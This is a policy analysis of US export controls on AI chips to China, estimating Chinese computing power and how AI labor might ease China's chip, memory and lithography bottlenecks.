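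The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the timing of advanced AI as the central question. If advanced AI arrives in two or three years, the controls could limit how widely China can use it. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably learn to make the chips itself, and the controls will have cost American companies revenue and hastened China's independence. Both parts of this argument could be right, because AI that does most remote work may arrive within a few years while its full effect on industry takes another decade.

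The same 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten reports a projection by the think tank IFP that allowing sales of advanced chips would cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. Using the essay's rule of one to two years for each tenfold advantage, a tenfold ratio gives a lead of one to two years, and a twofold ratio gives four to seven months. If both countries need equally long to get past their bottlenecks, the head-start formula gives these gains:

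| Doubling time | Leader's gain with 10 times the computing power | With 2 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 to 4.0 times | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 to 2.0 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 1.1 to 1.3 times | Under 1.1 times |
| 30 years | 1.02 to 1.05 times | About 1.01 times |

To overtake China in manufacturing, the United States needs a 1.7-fold gain. If output doubled every year, the controls would determine whether it reached that gain. If output took five years to double, it would fall short with or without them. The rule is rough, and if the leads were twice as long, a tenfold advantage could be just enough even with a five-year doubling time. With a thirty-year doubling time, the gain would still be under 10%.

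Opponents of the controls argue that owning chips matters less when growth is gradual. Chips tend to go wherever they earn the most, through smuggling or rental if necessary, and the gains go to the countries that use AI well. A country that allows AI into its factories and clinics could do better than one that owns more chips but keeps AI out. This is a good point about long transitions, in which AI has decades to spread.

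Renting chips from American cloud companies is a poor substitute for owning them. A Chinese developer that rents has less control over how the chips are set up, and the United States could order the companies to cut it off. Export controls can have an effect even when they are partly evaded. Russia kept selling oil under sanctions, but throughout 2024 and 2025 it had to accept $15 to $20 less per barrel than the world price. Chips are easier to restrict than oil because a few companies make nearly all of the best ones.

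If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips now in use will make up only about 6% of the total in three years, even if none wear out. A country that wants to keep its lead through a long transition therefore has to renew that lead every year. Limiting China's access to the machines it needs to make its own chips does more to preserve a lead over China than blocking any one year's chip sales to it.

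Suppose AI can do most remote work by 2028. With a three-year transition, American bottlenecks would lift around 2031, probably while China was still short of chips. Controls on chip sales would be most valuable then, and new limits on machines would only just have begun to affect Chinese AI. With a ten-year transition, the United States would reach the same point around 2038. China expects to have caught up in chips by then, so the controls would help American industry only if they delayed that considerably or if the early lead in AI had kept growing on its own. The United States would do better to spend the intervening years expanding its supply of electricity, machine tools and trained workers.

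If the transition takes thirty years, controls imposed today would have almost no effect on which country has more factories at the end. They could still be worthwhile because of the work AI workers can do at a computer from the start, such as writing software, finding security flaws and planning military operations. But China can retaliate by restricting exports of magnets and batteries, as it did with rare earths in 2025. The United States needs these imports most while it is building its own supply chains, so a longer transition leaves it exposed to retaliation for more years.

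## Whether China could use AI labor to remove its own chip shortage

Export controls are meant to create a bottleneck. If AI workers can find substitutes for rare earths or get power plants connected sooner, they might also help China make more chips, or do more with the chips it has. The controls would then stop working earlier than their supporters expect.

### The controls in December 2026

The oldest restrictions, which date from the first Trump administration, keep ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In October 2022 the United States also restricted the most powerful AI chips and many chipmaking tools. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for China. When the United States tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, which it sold in China until April 2025.

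In December 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The following month, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced the presumption that officials would refuse licenses for certain advanced chips with case-by-case review. It also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China under this policy.

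Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad, which was generally legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that American officials were mapping these rentals. A new rule took effect on November 19, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already exceed this threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers.

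The supply was tightening even before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that a rack of its B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market. But a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

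### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up the chips from each source. It measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many calculations per second:

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 190,000 to 1.3 million |
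| Chinese-made chips | 900,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, the share is 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI found. ChinaTalk separately estimated the total from how much computing China's AI companies seem to need and also got 2.8 million, but it warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

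Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI counted allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues conclude from shipping data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1,750 watts per H100-equivalent, that would be at least 860,000 H100-equivalents. This is about twice ChinaTalk's central estimate, though it includes chips that arrived in 2026.

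By October 2026 the think tank IFP put China's total at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. American-designed chips would account for about 65% of the 2027 figure. IFP made this forecast before the November rule and assumed that rented computing would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million.

The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts total American computing power at about six times China's. The difference is larger between individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers and found that it had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

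### Models that need less computing

China has made the most visible progress in software. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers make efficiency central to their research, largely out of necessity. Chan (2026) describes several methods. Many Chinese models run only a few of their many parts for each token. DeepSeek found a way for a model to look back at only selected parts of a long text. Moonshot, another Chinese company, trained a model to work with four-bit numbers, which need a quarter of the memory of the usual sixteen-bit ones.

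Chinese companies also train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Chan considers this a serious problem but thinks it can't explain all of their progress, because they have also published methods that American researchers recognize as new. IFP attributes more of the progress to distillation. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

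People did most of this work, but AI has begun to contribute. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had made one important piece of code for training the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. AI workers can try thousands of such changes and time each one automatically, so China could do the same. Larger ideas, such as a new model architecture, need test runs on many chips, so the chip shortage slows down some of the research that would reduce its effects.

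Efficient software can also bring idle chips into use. Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that China is short of advanced computing while some of its weaker chips sit underused, partly because software doesn't run well on them. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the software for Chinese chips was poorly documented and full of bugs. AI programmers seem well suited to fixing this, because they can rewrite a program for a Huawei chip and immediately check whether it gives the same results and how fast it runs. If better software raised the useful share of a chip's capacity from 30% to 40%, China would get a third more computing from the same chips. It could make that gain only once, however, and Nvidia's software keeps improving too.

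### Designing better chips

AI can already do parts of chip design. AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2025 that its system QiMeng had designed a complete processor roughly as fast as the Arm Cortex-A53, a phone processor design from 2012. That processor is far simpler than a modern AI chip.

Huawei's recent designs show how much clever engineering can ease a shortage, whether people or AI do it. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that are very scarce in China. A model needs fast memory mainly while it writes an answer, and less while it reads the question. Huawei therefore made a version of its Ascend 950 for reading, which probably uses ordinary, slower memory, and saved its HBM for a version for writing. According to Epoch AI, the reading version accounts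 for half of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei will make this year.

The company's longer-term plan is to stack the computing circuits as well. Caixin Global (2026) reports that this technique, LogicFolding, should fit 238 million transistors above each square millimeter in Huawei's next phone chips. The process that makes Nvidia's newest AI chips fits about 224 million in a single layer. But a factory still has to print every layer, so stacking improves each chip more than it increases the number of transistors China can make. The first AI chip to use LogicFolding should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked AI chip.

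AI workers could shorten the design stage, which usually takes years. Huawei recently moved up the schedule for one of its AI chips by nine months, ServerNews reports, though it is unclear how much AI contributed. After the design is finished, the first samples take months to make.

### Yields, memory and machines

Without EUV machines, Chinese factories use older lithography machines and print the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes time and can add defects. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that work is

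yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose D is 0.2 per square centimeter. A 665-square-millimeter piece of silicon, the size in Huawei's 2025 chip, then works 26% of the time. At 400 square millimeters, the size in the new one, the yield is 45%. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei made the pieces smaller.

AI workers could search the records of thousands of machines for the cause of a defect, as chipmakers' own software already does to some extent. If they halved the defects in this example, the yield of the smaller piece would rise from 45% to 67%. A perfect process would give 2.2 times as many working pieces, or five times as many if the real yield were as low as 20%. Either gain would be valuable but would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, which makes about 25 times as much computing power. Chinese factories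 publish little about their yields, so outsiders can't tell how much AI has already raised them. Engineers also have to test each proposed fix on real wafers, which take about three months to pass through an advanced factory, although they can test a few steps separately in less time.

Better yields would also add few chips if something else limits production. Chan says China's main bottleneck is its capacity to make advanced chips. But SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make the computing pieces for Huawei's chips by the tens of millions a year if it made nothing else, which suggests that memory is the limit instead. Epoch AI also identifies memory as the main limit, based on a more recent estimate that counts Huawei's chips by the type of memory they use. About 430,000 of this year's chips use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier,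 and that supply will probably run out by the end of the year.

Memory makers face a similar problem with yields. If a stack has eight layers and each one goes on correctly 95% of the time, 66% of the stacks work. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of the stacks work. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in HBM, with the next generation planned for 2027, while Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. But China also needs much more HBM, which takes new factories and equipment.

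Epoch AI's forecast shows how lower computing power per gigabyte of memory could hold Huawei back even as its memory shortage eases. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, but by 2028 it will have only 11 times as much. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Together, these ratios imply that a Huawei that relied on Chinese memory would go from about half a percent of Nvidia's output to about 1%, despite a large increase in its memory supply.

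Replacing the foreign machines is likely to take longest. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese version of the older type of lithography machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. Chan expects commercial use to be years away, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have EUV machines in production before 2030. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in mass production only around 2019. China can move faster than ASML did because it knows the method works. AI workers could simulate the light source and mirrors, but suppliers must still learn to polish the mirrors almost perfectly, and engineers must run the machine for months to find out how often it breaks down. Factories for advanced chips already move wafers automatically, so general-purpose robots would help less there than on a building site.

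### A difficulty for both camps

Someone who expects AI to remove every physical bottleneck within a few years has to explain why China's chip shortage would last. If AI workers can design and equip enough factories to double American industry, they should be able to expand Chinese chipmaking in a similar way. On that view, export controls might hold China back for only a few years.

If physical limits last for decades, export controls should also constrain China for a long time, since few products are harder to copy than an EUV machine. But the AI workers China lacks would then be worth less. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, a country with ten times as much cognitive work as its rival was only about 4% richer while other tasks stayed fixed. The controls would keep China short of AI labor it could not yet use fully, except in work such as cyberattacks and weapons design that needs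 little besides computers.

Supporters of controls can reasonably answer the first difficulty by saying that the shortage only has to last until the American lead has served its purpose. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and others as arguing that the United States has a limited window before AI can build its own successors. Opponents such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect more gradual progress and think tighter controls would mostly lead China to do without American chips. Chan thinks the controls have slowed China but are unlikely to stop it in the long run, and may even speed up its chip industry. Chinese-made chips took 41% of the domestic market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. But the controls also removed most of the competition, so this is weaker evidence of the industry's success than it seems.

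Some bottlenecks are also harder to remove than others. Many companies know how to make transformers, so a country that is short of them needs more factories. Only ASML has ever sold an EUV machine. AI could therefore help the United States expand its power supply within a few years while China was still learning to make lithography machines. This explanation is plausible, but it also applies to anything the United States can't make and might be unable to buy in a conflict, such as certain magnets. Binder's model of rapid growth assumes such gaps in know-how don't exist.

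China has fewer AI workers to put on the problem, but it probably has enough. At Epoch AI's central estimate of 15 workers per H100, 2.8 million H100-equivalents could run about 42 million AI workers. One percent of them would be 420,000, while SMIC employs about 20,000 people. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 1% would be about 23,000. Most Chinese chips are in use for other work, but the government could easily reserve a small share for chip engineering. Model quality may matter more than the number of workers, because a better model might solve a problem that any number of copies of a weaker one would miss. Once China had enough capable AI workers, machines and test wafers would limit its progress.

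A stronger reply is that American chips are improving too. The think tank CFR calculated from the companies' plans that the best American AI chips would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. American designers can use AI as well, and they can send their designs to better factories.

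More efficient software does not change a six-to-one lead if both countries can use it. Both probably can, because Chinese companies publish their methods. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that China's chip shortage prompted many of the ideas that developers elsewhere now use.

But the gap in output also depends on how much cognitive work both countries have, not just on the ratio between them. Suppose cognitive work is twice its original level in one country and 12 times in the other. In the weak-links model, with σ at 0.3 and everything else fixed, the second country's output is about 4% higher. If better software then gives both countries ten times as much cognitive work, the ratio is still six to one, but the difference in output nearly vanishes because both are close to the ceiling set by the other inputs. Software efficiency therefore helps the follower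 most when other bottlenecks last. If those bottlenecks disappear, the larger AI workforce becomes valuable again.

### When the gap closes and when it widens

Whether China catches up depends on growth rates. If the leader starts with R times as much computing power, and each year the leader's total is multiplied by a and the follower's by b, then

gap after t years = R × (a/b)^t

The gap closes only if b is larger than a, and the two are equal after ln R / ln(b/a) years. Starting from six to one, four years of steady growth give:

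| Follower's yearly growth | Follower's total after 4 years | Gap if leader grows 2.6-fold a year | Gap if leader grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5 times today's | 54 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 1.9-fold | 13 times | 21 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 2.6-fold | 46 times | 6 to 1 | Follower ahead |
| 4-fold | 256 times | 1.1 to 1 | Follower ahead |

A follower can thus have 13 times as many chips as before and still be much further behind the leader. The 13-fold increase may matter more for factories that need a certain number of AI workers and can't use more, while the gap may matter more in a contest in AI research.

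IFP's forecast of 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027 implies that China's computing will grow 1.9-fold. Growth would be about 1.5-fold if the November rule kept rented computing at its present level, and about 1.3-fold if China lost all of its rented computing. With American computing growing 2.6-fold, the ratio of American to Chinese computing after one year would be roughly 8 to 1, 10 to 1 or 12 to 1, respectively. Rhodium Group also expects 12 to 1 in 2027 if the United States enforces the controls strictly and stops H200 sales. If the United States instead lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, Rhodium expects the ratio to peak at 7 to 1 and fall to 5 or 3 to 1 by 2030.

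Under strict enforcement, the gap between American and Chinese computing power in 2030 depends mainly on how well Chinese factories do. Rhodium expects a gap of 17 to 1 if they expand slowly and 5 to 1 if they do very well. To narrow the gap from 12 to 1 to 5 to 1 in three years, China's computing power would have to grow about a third faster each year than America's. If America's doubled every year, China's would have to grow 2.7-fold every year, mostly using chips and memory made in China.

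The gap could also narrow because the leader slows down. If American computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, being four years behind means having one forty-sixth as much. If shortages of electricity or memory slowed that growth to 1.3-fold a year, China would eventually have about a third as much computing power as the United States, even if it remained four years behind.
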